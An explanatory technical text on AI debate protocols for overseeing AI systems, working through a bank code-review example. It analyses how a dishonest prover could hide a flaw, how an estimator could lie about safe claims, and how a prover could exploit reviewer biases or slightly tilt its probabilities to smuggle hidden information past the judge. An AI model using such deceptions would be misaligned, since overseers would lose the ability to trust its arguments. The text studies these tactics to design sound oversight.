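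Both AIs predict what a person would say at such a step, using what they have learned about people in training. Only the judge asks real people. If people always agree on the answer, the rules are:

1. The prover claims that following the instructions leads to "yes", and writes down the result of every step.
2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier results that the step depends on.
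3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question. If the step is right, the prover wins. If it is wrong, the critic wins.

For example, suppose the prover claims to have worked out a bank account's closing balance after 10,000 transactions, and writes down the running balance after each one. The balance is 12,480 euros before transaction 6,217, in which the customer deposits 103 euros. The prover's only mistake is to add 130 instead of 103, so it writes 12,610 instead of 12,583.

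The critic does the same calculation and compares the results. The results agree for 6,216 steps and differ by 27 euros at every step after that. But only the first of those later steps is wrong, because each balance after it follows correctly from the one before. If the critic named step 8,000, the judge would find a correct addition there and rule for the prover, so the critic names the first step where the results differ.

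| Party | Steps it works through |
| --- | --- |
| Prover | 10,000 |
| Critic | 6,217 to find the mistake, or 10,000 if there is none |
| Judge with a critic | 1 |
| Judge alone, checking in order | 6,217 to find the mistake, or 10,000 if there is none |
| Judge alone, checking 100 random steps | 100, with a 1 percent chance of finding the mistake |

At a minute per step, checking everything would take the judge about 167 hours. With the critic's help, it takes a minute.

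Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge has to read. Suppose each step combines two earlier yes-or-no results into a new one. The judge reads the number of the disputed step, which takes about log₂ T bits for T steps, and three more bits for the step's result and its two inputs. The total is 17 bits for 10,000 steps and 23 for a million.

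In another version of the protocol, the prover first states only the balance halfway through instead of sending all 10,000, and the critic identifies which half contains the mistake. They repeat this on that half, and after 14 rounds a single step remains. This resembles the recursive debate about prime numbers, where a critic with limited computing power had to guess which half to challenge. Here the critic can do the whole calculation itself, so it can find the half with the mistake without guessing.

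### What happens if nobody names a faulty step

The 2024 rules don't let the critic stay silent when people's answers are fixed. It must name a step, and if every step is right, whichever one it names will pass the check and the prover will win. The 2026 version lets the critic accept the argument, and the prover wins then too. It also lets the critic object that the argument ends in a different answer from the one the prover claimed. (The 2024 rules omit this check, although the proof relies on it.)

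This is a default-accept rule, but it covers only arguments that the prover has written out in full. A missing step fails the judge's check just as a wrong one does. The prover must therefore supply the whole argument, and the critic must then show that a specific part is wrong.

Accepting by default was dangerous with obfuscated arguments because the critic couldn't find the flaw. A fully written-out argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one wrong step, and an honest critic can find it by working through the argument once. This takes about as much work as writing the argument, so if a capable critic finds nothing, the argument is probably sound.

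The trick with RSA-2048 also fails. To show that no prime up to X divides the number, the dishonest debater would have to write out more than 10³⁰⁰ divisions or find a shorter argument that the critic could read.

The rule can still reject correct claims. Suppose an honest prover gets each step wrong with probability 1 in 10,000, independently of the others. It writes a 10,000-step argument without error only 37 percent of the time, so a thorough critic wins the other 63 percent of debates, even if some of the errors don't affect the answer. If the designer allows a second attempt, the prover can use the critic's objection to correct the argument.

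False acceptances depend mostly on the critic. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful, and that both assumptions may be false. The 2024 theorem allows the dishonest side unlimited computing power, but it assumes the honest side can predict human judgements accurately. In a comment about a later protocol, posted under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving wrote that the critic needs to know what the prover knows. He expected a stronger or very different prover to find arguments the critic couldn't defend against.

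The judge can also be the weak point. If people reliably mistake a certain kind of wrong step for a right one, a dishonest prover can put its error in a step of that kind, and a critic that points out the error will lose. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves this problem to future work. It guarantees that the verdict matches what people would conclude if they carefully judged every step, so the verdict is only as reliable as their judgement.

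Chen and colleagues tried to do without the critic. Without one, a judge can't rely on spot checks if a single wrong answer among thousands can change the result, just as a misplaced comma in a legal contract can cost millions. But some results stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. For these, Chen and colleagues designed single-prover protocols in which the number of questions to people grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. They suggest that designers could make more tasks robust in this way by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

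The default matters even more after training. The 2024 proposal is to keep running the debate when people use the model, but without human judges, and to trust the prover's answer unless the critic points out a flaw. A critic that objects without good reason loses in training, but nobody checks its objections in use, so it can block a correct answer. There is also no judge to notice a flaw that the critic misses.

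### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. The protocol's second version treats a human judgement as the answer of a person picked at random. If three quarters of people would say that a caffeine study is clearly flawed, the answer is "flawed" with probability 0.75.

At each step, the prover now states a probability. The debate can't continue without a definite result, so the two AIs draw one at random using that probability. Either AI could cheat if it drew alone, so each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They then add the two numbers and drop any whole part. For example, 0.6 and 0.7 add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3. That is below the stated probability of 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. As long as one AI picks at random, the other can't influence the draw.

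The critic can stop the debate at any step where it thinks the prover's probability is wrong. The judge then asks many people that question and compares their answers with the probability. If the two are close enough, the prover wins, and otherwise the critic does.

If the critic never stops the debate, the verdict is the last result in the prover's transcript. An honest prover usually wins, but it can lose without any objection because it claims only that the instructions lead to "yes" at least two thirds of the time, and the draws can still produce a "no". Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that an honest prover wins at least 60 percent of the time when this claim is true. When the instructions lead to "yes" less than a third of the time, an honest critic keeps any prover from winning more than 40 percent of the time. Taking a majority vote over 101 independent debates reduces the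 chance of a wrong verdict to about 2 percent at most.

Small errors in the probabilities could add up over thousands of steps, so the theorem limits how sensitive the final result can be to them. If no judgement's probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than K times that amount. K is low when the result is the average of many people's answers, and very high when it depends on whether an odd number of people said "yes", because a single changed answer then reverses the result.

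The table shows how the required resources grow, ignoring constant factors. T is the number of steps, l is the length of a question to a person, and S is the amount of memory the calculation uses.

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed answers, full transcript | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Fixed answers, repeated halving | T log T | S log T | constant |
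| Varying answers | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The number of human judgements in the last row doesn't depend on T, but it can be enormous. The judge compares the prover's probability with the answers of 192d² × ln 100 people, where d is 150K rounded up. If K is 1, that is about 20 million answers about a single step. Much of this comes from the generous margins in the proof, so a practical version could probably use far fewer. The theory also guarantees real savings only if K is much smaller than the square root of T, which is 100 when the argument has 10,000 steps.

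*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that because the judge tolerates small errors, a prover can tilt its probabilities slightly at every step without losing the debate. Over a long enough transcript, the tilts can convey information unrelated to the verdict. For example, a prover arguing truthfully that a bridge is unsafe might choose its evidence to hint that neglected maintenance was to blame. Holland and colleagues propose letting the critic also object to a consistent tilt across many steps, which gives the judge more to check.

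### What the prover has to write

The prover has to write down the argument that its answer works, but not how it found the answer. It may have tried a thousand designs for the bank's software before settling on one, and the argument only has to cover that one. The critic only has to check this argument, so it doesn't need to repeat the search.

Even so, the whole argument can be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post by the protocol's designers, points out that a model may solve a problem in steps that people can't judge, using shortcuts it learned in training. If the solution takes 10,000 such steps, and each takes 10,000 steps to explain to a person, the full human-checkable argument has 100 million steps.

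A recursive debate would need only 20,000 written steps. The prover would write out its own 10,000 steps, the critic would challenge one, and the prover would explain that one in another 10,000. But if neither AI knows which of the first 10,000 steps is wrong, the critic doesn't know which one to challenge, and the obfuscated argument problem returns.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids this by making the prover write out all 100 million steps. It therefore gives up the original hope of debate, which was to check a vast argument by visiting a small part of it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers using it on claims that split repeatedly into subclaims. The judge would need to ask only one question, but the debaters' work would grow with the size of the whole tree of subclaims, which the paper calls "infeasible in most cases".

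*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates the difference with a code review. In a recursive debate, the critic might say that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The prover traces the function's steps on that input, and the critic disputes a step that calls a software library. The prover cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number, and the prover has explained only the part of the code that the critic challenged.

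In doubly-efficient debate, the prover must document in advance how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism, such as a dispute over the library version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement a "significant sacrifice".

Requiring the whole argument in writing may be reasonable for the bank's 4,000 lines. If each line needed 25 steps of explanation, the prover would write 100,000 steps, the critic would read them all, and the reviewer would check one. But the explanation would also have to cover whatever the new code depends on, including the payment system around it and the libraries it calls. And a prover that judges the change safe mainly because it resembles earlier safe changes may have no such explanation to write.

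## Making the prover show where the doubter is wrong

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which is meant to settle a huge argument without making the prover write all of it out. As in recursive debate, the prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the debate follows only one of them. But the critic, here called the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to say which one is false. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

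A prover that can't show where the estimator is wrong earns nothing, on average, for a false claim, even if the estimator can't locate the flaw. This is a default-reject rule, but one that makes doubt risky for the estimator. The estimator has to put numbers on its doubt about particular subclaims instead of just asserting that there is a flaw somewhere. A prover that knows the subclaims are true can profit from every number that is too low.

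### Estimating instead of pointing

Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a code change that puts all the logic for some task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't easily say where they are, and the programmer who wrote it probably can't either. In earlier recursive debates, a critic in this position had to guess which part to attack. If one part in four is faulty at each level, the critic has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right through five levels.

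The estimator can report that, as far as it knows, each part has a 1/4 chance of being the faulty one. The prover then chooses which part the debate examines next. A dishonest prover will steer away from any flaw it knows about, but it still has to show that the estimator was wrong about the part it picks. It can't do so reliably unless it knows more about the parts than the estimator does.

### The rules

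The question x has a correct answer L(x), which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The designer chooses the depth d, which is how many times the debate splits a claim, and a number ρ that limits how fragile an argument may be. The stability condition is that if no subclaim's probability is off by more than some amount, the conclusion's probability should be off by at most ρ times that amount. We write r for 1/ρ. The rounds are numbered from d down to 0.

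1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is "yes". The protocol draws a "yes" or "no" at random with that probability. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns rᵈ⁺¹.
2. In round k, the prover makes a call, s, on the estimator's probability p for the current claim. The call is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The prover also splits the claim into q subclaims.
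3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from those probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true (m = 1) or false (m = 0). The prover earns rᵏ × s × (m − p).
5. The prover picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and the estimator's probability for it becomes the new p.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until round 0, when the judge decides the remaining claim directly. If the verdict is h, again 1 or 0, the prover earns s × (h − p).

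The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. The reward in step 4 is a consistency check. If the estimator gave a claim a probability of 0.2 but its figures for the subclaims imply 0.6, a prover that said "too low" earns the difference, on average. Because r is 1/ρ, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, reaching 1 at the final check.

The judge needs evidence to decide the last claim, such as the lines of code in dispute. A copy of the prover supplies this evidence. As with cross-examination, the copy can't tailor its evidence to the point under attack, because it hasn't seen the debate.

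### One hole in four parts

Suppose the prover divides the bank's change into four parts, and the change is safe only if all four are sound. The reviewer has time to check one part properly. With a single split (d = 1) and ρ = 4, the stakes are 1/16 for the opening answer, 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the reviewer's check.

Now suppose that exactly one part contains a security hole. Both AIs can tell from the look of the code that something is wrong, but neither can tell which part it is in. The estimator can reason through the parts in order:

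- The first part is faulty with probability 1/4.
- If the first is sound, the second is faulty with probability 1/3.
- If the first two are sound, the third is faulty with probability 1/2.
- If the first three are sound, the fourth is certainly faulty.

The chance that all four parts are sound is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 0 = 0, so the estimator can rate the change as certainly unsafe even though it gives each part, taken alone, a 3/4 chance of being sound.

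A dishonest prover claims that the change is safe. The estimator gives that claim a probability of 0, so the random draw never matches it, and the prover earns nothing for its opening answer. The prover then says the estimate of 0 is too low. Every combination the protocol can draw from the estimator's probabilities contains a faulty part, so the consistency reward is 1/4 × (0 − 0) = 0. Next, the prover picks a part, say the third, and says its estimate of 0.75 is too low. The reviewer finds the part sound three times in four, and the prover gains 0.25. Otherwise the prover loses 0.75, so its average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. Its average gain is also zero if it says the estimate is too high.

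If the prover had admitted that the change was unsafe, the draw would have matched its answer every time, and the prover would have earned 1/16 from the same estimator.

An estimator does worse if it gives every part a 0.75 chance of being sound but treats the parts as independent. Its figures then imply a 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32 chance that the change is safe, which contradicts its opening figure of 0. The prover gains about 0.08, more than it could have gained by being honest, so the estimator has to give probabilities for whole combinations. An estimator that plays the old game and declares the third part faulty for certain does much worse. The prover picks the third part, says that its probability of 0 is too low, and is right three times in four, for an average gain of 0.75.

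### Smaller and smaller errors

The prover can try to hide the hole further by splitting the third part into four pieces. The hole is in the third part with probability 1/4, and if it is there, one of the four pieces contains it, so each piece is faulty with probability 1/16. The prover will most likely end up at a sound piece, for which the estimator's figure of 15/16 is off by only 1/16. In general, the estimator's error at a sound subclaim is 1/q after one split into q parts and 1/q² after two.

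So the deeper a dishonest prover hides the flaw, the less it gains each time it evades detection. In the 1,024-leaf argument described earlier, after ten levels of splitting, the estimator is off by 1/1,024 at a sound leaf. The prover gains that much almost every time, but about once in 1,024 times it lands on the false leaf and loses nearly 1, which cancels the gains. In the old recursive debate, the same prover would have won 1,023 times out of 1,024.

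### Why the stakes grow

A true claim needs protection from a dishonest estimator. Suppose all four parts of the change are sound, and the prover knows it. An honest estimator gives the change a probability of 1, and the prover earns 1/16, or 0.0625. A dishonest estimator gives it 0, so the prover earns nothing for its opening answer. The prover then objects that 0 is too low and splits the change into its four parts.

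The estimator can now report that all four parts are sound, which contradicts its opening figure. Or it can stay consistent by acting as if one unknown part is faulty, which means giving each part a 0.75 probability of being sound. The prover then picks any part and challenges 0.75 as too low, and the reviewer confirms that it is.

| Estimator's response to a safe change | Opening answer | Consistency check | Reviewer's check | Prover's total |
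| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Doubts the change, then admits the parts are sound | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Doubts the change, then spreads the doubt over the parts | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the rising stakes, the estimator loses 0.25 by lying and 0.0625 by being honest. If every stake were 1, it would lose 1 by being honest and still lose only 0.25 by spreading the doubt, so it would do better by doubting everything.

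The same reasoning works at any depth. Suppose the estimator's opening probability is off by e. This saves it rᵈ⁺¹ × e on the opening answer. To stay consistent, it must carry the error down into the subclaims. Stability means that it can't shrink the largest error by more than a factor of ρ at each split. But the stake grows by a factor of ρ at the same time, so the bill never gets smaller. By the end the estimator has paid at least rᵈ × e. Its net loss is at least

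(rᵈ − rᵈ⁺¹) × e,

which is positive whenever ρ is greater than 1. In the table it is 1/4 − 1/16, or 0.1875.

Brown-Cohen and Irving described a slightly different version in their June 2025 post, in which the judge decides whether the estimator's figures are consistent and the stakes more than double each round. They made the same argument for honesty, that one success late in the debate outweighs all the prover's earlier losses.

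### What Brown-Cohen and his colleagues proved

The main theorem concerns V, the prover's total reward, for questions drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It assumes that the honest prover knows the answer to the question and to every subclaim that could come up, and that the honest prover's arguments are stable. Each of these two assumptions may fail on at most a fraction γ of the questions.

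- **Completeness:** some honest prover can expect, on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions and against any estimator whatever, E[V] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.
- **Soundness:** for every prover strategy A there is an estimator, with limited computing power, such that on average over the questions E[V] ≤ Pr[A(x) = L(x)]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Here Pr[A(x) = L(x)] is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a small allowance that shrinks as the estimator computes more. An honest prover can therefore secure a reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, while a prover that is wrong half the time can expect only about half of that.

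Soundness needs neither assumption, so if they fail, the protocol stops rewarding some true claims but doesn't start rewarding false ones. A dishonest prover gains almost nothing even with the most fragile argument it can find, full of subclaims nobody can answer.

The assumption that the prover knows the answers to its own subclaims matters, because uncertainty about where a flaw is can hurt whichever side has to prove something. Take the faulty change again, with an honest prover that reports the hole but can't locate it. An estimator could give the change a 0.75 chance of being safe and assert that the four parts are either all sound (0.75) or all faulty (0.25). These figures are consistent, and 0.75 is right for each part on average, so the prover can't show that any of them is wrong. It earns 0.25 × 1/16, about 0.016, for a correct answer that should have earned 0.0625.

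The second theorem concerns what happens when both AIs play well, in a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. (In prover-verifier games, the verifier had to lead. Here the scoring rules are already fixed before either AI moves.) Suppose each of the two assumptions fails on at most a share ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions, and the allowance η is also ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. If neither player could gain as much as ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ by changing strategy, then

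Pr[A(x) = L(x)] > 1 − 5ε.

The 5 comes from comparing the prover's possible rewards, measured in units of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. An honest prover could get at least 1 − 2ε, while a prover that is wrong on a share w of the questions can get at most 1 − w + ε. Switching to honesty would therefore gain the wrong prover at least w − 3ε. The approximate equilibrium rules out gains of 2ε or more, so w must be less than 5ε.

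The conditions for this are strict. To clear the bank's threshold of 0.9, the designer needs ε to be at most 0.02. With ρ = 4, each assumption can then fail on at most 1 question in 800 if there is a single split, and on at most about 1 in 200,000 if there are five. Training also has to reach the equilibrium, which it didn't do when Guan and Hou (2026) tried the protocol with small language models in *When Debate Fails*.

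### Probabilities the prover can't tell from the truth

The soundness half is the surprising one, because the estimator may be unable to answer any of the subclaims. The proof borrows an idea from cryptography. The estimator's probabilities only need to be good enough that this particular prover can't tell them from the truth.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea for predictions in general. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes the basic test. Someone draws a case at random, then draws an outcome for it using either the true probability or the predicted one. A tester sees both the case and the outcome. The predictions pass if no tester from a chosen class behaves noticeably differently depending on which probability was used.

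For the bank, a case is one part of a code change and the outcome is a label, "sound" or "faulty". In one pile the labels are correct. In the other, the estimator has labelled each part at random, choosing "sound" with probability 3/4. A tester that can find security holes will quickly see that the labels in the second pile don't match the code. Without that ability, a tester sees only that about three quarters of the labels in each pile are "sound", with no pattern it can connect to the code.

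In prover-estimator debate, the testers are small programs that can consult the prover's own strategy. Let h be the estimator's probabilities and f a test that returns a number between −1 and 1. The estimates are good enough if, for every such test,

|average of f with true answers − average of f with answers drawn from h| < δ,

where δ is a small number.

The proof builds such estimates by repeated correction. It starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability, so each part of the change has a 0.5 chance of being sound. A prover could gain 0.25 on average by always claiming that this figure is too low. The proof therefore shifts the probabilities in the direction of the prover's objection, and in the four-part example the 0.5 figure moves towards 0.75.

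Suppose the prover has also noticed that half of all holes are in the code that handles dates, and a sixth are in each of the other three parts. It can call the date part's estimate of 0.75 too high and gain 0.25 on average. The next corrections lower the date part's estimate to 0.5 and raise the others to 5/6. After that, the prover can't expect to gain from another call. Neither AI has located the hole in any particular change, but the estimates now reflect everything the prover knew about where holes tend to be.

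Each correction brings the estimates closer to the truth, and standard results on this procedure (online gradient descent) limit the number of corrections to roughly 2^q/δ².

Such estimates limit the prover's reward because each round's reward is itself a test that the estimates have passed. The consistency reward would stay within δ of its value if the subclaims' answers were the true ones. With true answers, the prover can gain only by knowing whether the estimator's earlier figure was too high or too low, and the estimates have passed a test for that too. So the prover gains less than 2δ from each round, and the designer can set δ so that it gains at most η from all the rounds together. The only other reward is the opening one, which depends on how often the prover's answer matches the estimator's random draw. Since the prover can't tell the draws from the truth, it matches them about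 as often as it is right.

Nobody can run this construction, however, because every correction compares the estimates with the true answers, and finding those could take an astronomical amount of computing. The proof shows only that a good estimator of moderate size exists, so training has to find it by other means. In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, the researcher Jacob Pfau suggested that an existence result might be too weak to matter in practice.

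The estimator also has to be able to consult the prover's strategy, or something very like it. Otherwise, a prover that knew where the flaw was could pick a sound part every time and collect 0.25 if the estimator didn't know. Irving explained in the same discussion that the two AIs would be the same model or similar ones. He thought that a prover shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can also read its thoughts or context.

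### What the estimates cost

The proof limits the size of the estimator to about

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

operations, ignoring constant factors, where n is the length of the question and each operation may consult the prover. The term 2^(3q) is there because the estimator has to handle a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. Going from four parts to eight multiplies the bound by about 8,000, so the prover has to split its claims into a few parts at a time.

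The allowance η is also a problem, because it is useful only if it is well below the honest reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which shrinks with every extra level. With ρ = 4, one more split makes 1/η² sixteen times larger. For the bank's four parts and a single split, with ε at 1 percent, the bound is about 42 billion operations for each unit of the question's length. This is a worst-case bound from a proof, so a trained model might well need far fewer operations, but the bound gives a designer little to plan with.

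In return, the protocol needs fewer debates to produce a useful training signal. Suppose each claim rests on a majority of nine studies, six of which support it. At least two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which makes ρ equal to 3. In ordinary recursive debate, a critic that can only guess would need about 9⁵, or 59,049, debates five levels deep to catch a single hidden flaw. The reward gap in prover-estimator debate shrinks with 3⁵, or 243. There is no such reduction for an argument that depends on every one of its parts, because its ρ equals q. This was the case in the four-part example, where the reviewer could have checked all four parts instead.

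### A score, and no verdict

The rule that a prover scores nothing for a false claim holds only on average. In the debate about the bank's faulty change, the reviewer checks a sound part three times in four, and the prover then finishes with 0.25, four times what an honest prover scores for a true claim. A reviewer who accepted every claim that ended with a positive score would accept three quarters of such changes.

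Prover-estimator debate therefore provides a reward that makes honesty the best strategy over many debates, but not a reliable ruling on the change in front of the reviewer. The bank gets a prover that is right about nearly all changes of the kind it trained on. A self-proving model provides a stronger guarantee, because its verifier is sound on every question.

The average is still informative, because the designer knows in advance what it should be. Rearranging the soundness bound gives

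Pr[A(x) = L(x)] ≥ (average reward − η) × ρᵈ⁺¹.

With one split and ρ = 4, an honest prover that knows its subject earns 0.0625. If training ends with an average of 0.06 and η is 0.000625, the prover is right on at least 95 percent of questions. If the average is 0.03 instead, the bound guarantees only 47 percent. We can't tell from that average alone whether the prover is lying about half the time or is honest but unable to support its answers with stable arguments.

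The bound assumes a good estimator. Against a bad one, a lying prover can earn any amount the game allows. An average well above 0.0625 is a clear sign of a bad estimator, because no prover can earn that much against a good one. But an average just below 0.0625 could still come from lies that a bad estimator fails to penalize. Before trusting the figure, a designer could freeze the prover and train a new estimator against it, much as researchers test verifiers with new attackers.

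Measuring the average also takes many debates, because a dishonest prover's results vary between +0.25 and −0.75. An average of 0.0625 is two standard errors above zero only after about 190 debates.

For training, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns from debates against an estimator that has adapted to it. A language model could produce the probabilities by answering each question many times, or the developer could use the probabilities it assigns to the words "true" and "false". Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also suggest giving the two sides different jobs, unlike in most debate experiments. In work like the bank's, one AI has to propose a solution and defend it anyway.

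### If the judge is biased

The method depends on the final check being correct. Charlie Steiner, a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what happens if people always misjudge a certain kind of claim. Suppose the bank's reviewer approves any code that contains reassuring comments, and the prover writes such comments in all four parts of the faulty change.

An estimator that gives each part its true probability of 0.75 loses 0.25, because the reviewer finds every part sound. If it predicts the reviewer's mistake and gives each part a probability of 1, it contradicts its opening figure of 0 and loses 0.25 in the consistency check. It loses least by agreeing from the start that the change is safe. That loss is 0.0625, so the false claim earns exactly as much as a true one would.

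Irving answered by separating biases in human judgment from flaws in debate itself. If people's biases would lead them to the wrong conclusion even after they judged every branch of the argument, debate would only get them to the same mistake with less work. Some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, and Irving wanted more research on them. He was particularly worried about using AI to do safety research, because people "love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes.

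### Letting the critic choose again

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras suspected that a guarantee on average was the best possible. In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol that works on every question for the same class of stable arguments. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, and if the sensitivity is above the limit ρ, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, the judge checks the last answer, and the prover wins if that answer is right.

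Li and colleagues consider a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the prover says 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong, so checking one at random finds an error at least about 26 percent of the time. But if the prover says exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one wrong answer could overturn it, and the critic would have to check all 50. The prover loses for relying on such a narrow margin.

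The critic has even less to do here than the estimator had. It only has to understand how the argument fits together, without knowing which subclaim is false, estimating where the flaw might be, or adapting to the prover's strategy. Following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than a Stackelberg game would.

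A single debate is weak evidence because a false claim may lose only once in ρᵈ debates, or once in 1,024 with ρ = 4 and five levels. But if the prover and the judge don't make mistakes, an honest prover with a stable argument never loses. The designer can therefore repeat the debate and reject the claim at the first loss without causing extra false rejections, as in the graph protocol. About 4,700 debates would catch a false claim with 99 percent probability. Checking the whole tree would take 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, judgements if every claim split into 99 papers.

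Li and colleagues also proved that nobody can do much better under the usual assumptions. If the AIs can learn about human judgement only by asking for it, the critic and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ questions to find a flaw reliably, even when the critic is honest and both can see the entire argument. Classical interactive proofs avoid this kind of limit by using the mathematical structure of the computation being checked. Doing the same here would require something like the source code of human judgement, which Li and colleagues think is implausible.

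## Which true claims the rule rejects, and whether they can be rescued

A true claim can lose in these protocols because its argument has too many parts that must all hold. Suppose the bank's change is safe only if each of its 100 parts is sound, and all of them are. A doubter gives each part a 0.99 chance of being sound, which is nearly right for each one. But if the parts are independent, the chance that all 100 are sound is, by that estimate, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

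The doubter can do even better by claiming that exactly one part is faulty and that it could be any of them. Each part still gets 0.99, but the change as a whole now gets 0. These figures are consistent, so the prover can only challenge one of the 0.99s, and it gains just 0.01 when the reviewer finds that part sound.

In prover-estimator debate with one split and ρ = 4, an estimator loses 0.0625 if it honestly accepts the change but only 0.01 if it doubts the change in this way, so it loses less by lying. Against an estimator that lies like this, the prover would also earn more by calling the safe change unsafe, because that answer alone earns 0.0625.

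### How fragile an argument is

The stability condition limits how much a doubter can gain from small errors. Let z be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, and let M be the rule that combines them into a conclusion. The estimator's probabilities produce a random list, z′. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every way of choosing those probabilities,

if Pr[z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ] ≤ ε for every subclaim i, then Pr[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε.

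The error on the conclusion can be at most ρ times the largest error on any subclaim, even if the errors are linked, as in the claim that exactly one part is faulty.

Li and colleagues show how to calculate the smallest ρ that an argument satisfies, called its fractional block sensitivity. They list every set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if all the answers in the set were wrong. They then give each subclaim a weight so that every such set has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. In the 100-part argument, any single part can overturn the conclusion, so each part needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 100.

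| Claim | Prover's answers | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 parts are sound | 100 sound | 1 | 100 |
| At least 90 of 100 parts are sound | 100 sound | 11 | 9.1 |
| Most of 99 papers agree | 66 agree | 17 | 3.9 |
| Most of 99 papers agree | 50 agree | 1 | 50 |

Unfortunately, many safety claims are like the one in the top row. Software is insecure if it has even one vulnerability, whereas a medical treatment can still be effective if a few of the studies supporting it are wrong. The bank could ask the prover to show only that at least 90 parts are sound, which is much easier to defend, but few banks would want payment software with up to ten faulty parts.

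The designer could instead set ρ to 100. The honest estimator's loss would then fall to 1/10,000, and lying would again be the more expensive choice. But this saves the reviewer very little work. By Li and colleagues' lower bound, the critic and the judge together need at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

questions to be right with probability 1 − ε, where d is the number of splits. To be right 95 percent of the time about the 100-part argument, they need at least 90 questions, and they could settle the matter for certain with 100.

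A critic that has learned to predict human answers doesn't have to ask people, so it can check all 100 parts itself and send one to the judge, as in doubly-efficient debate. But this rescues only true claims whose arguments are short enough to write out in full.

### Why false claims gain nothing from fragility

Soundness holds without stability, which Brown-Cohen and Irving describe as "required for usefulness, but not for safety". Suppose that one of the 100 parts does contain a hole and neither AI knows which. An honest estimator now gives the same figures that the dishonest one gave before, 0.99 for each part and 0 for the whole change. The prover gains nothing on average by challenging any of them, as with the hole in four parts.

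The reviewer therefore sees the same probabilities whether the change is safe and the estimator is lying, or the change is faulty and the estimator is honest. In both cases, a single check will usually find a sound part. A protocol that rewarded the prover generously here would reward it for hiding a flaw, so it can't reward the safe change either unless someone can make the argument for it more robust.

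### Adding independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and Irving propose rescuing true claims that the rule rejects by supporting each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who used it to design reliable circuits from unreliable components.

For the bank, the evidence that one part is sound might include a specialist's opinion, a set of tests and a comparison with the old software's output. Suppose a doubter gives each piece of evidence a 0.9 chance of being right and has to treat the pieces as independent. The table shows the resulting probability that all 100 parts are sound.

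| Pieces of evidence per part | Chance of a wrong majority on one part | Chance that all 100 majorities are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 42% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 91% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 97% |

With eleven pieces per part, a doubt of 0.1 about each piece becomes a doubt of only 0.03 about the conclusion. The 2025 theorem required errors to shrink in this way. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, an estimator that assigns 90 percent probability to each subclaim should assign a higher probability, such as 95 percent, to the main claim.

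The original paper gave the general version. Its Definition 8.1 covers questions in which enough independent evidence supports every basic claim, and Theorem 8.3 uses voting to turn any such question into one with a stable argument. Each piece of evidence must have an error probability below ε/(4n), whatever the other pieces show, where n is the length of the question. If ε is 0.1 and n is 1,000, that means fewer than one error in 40,000.

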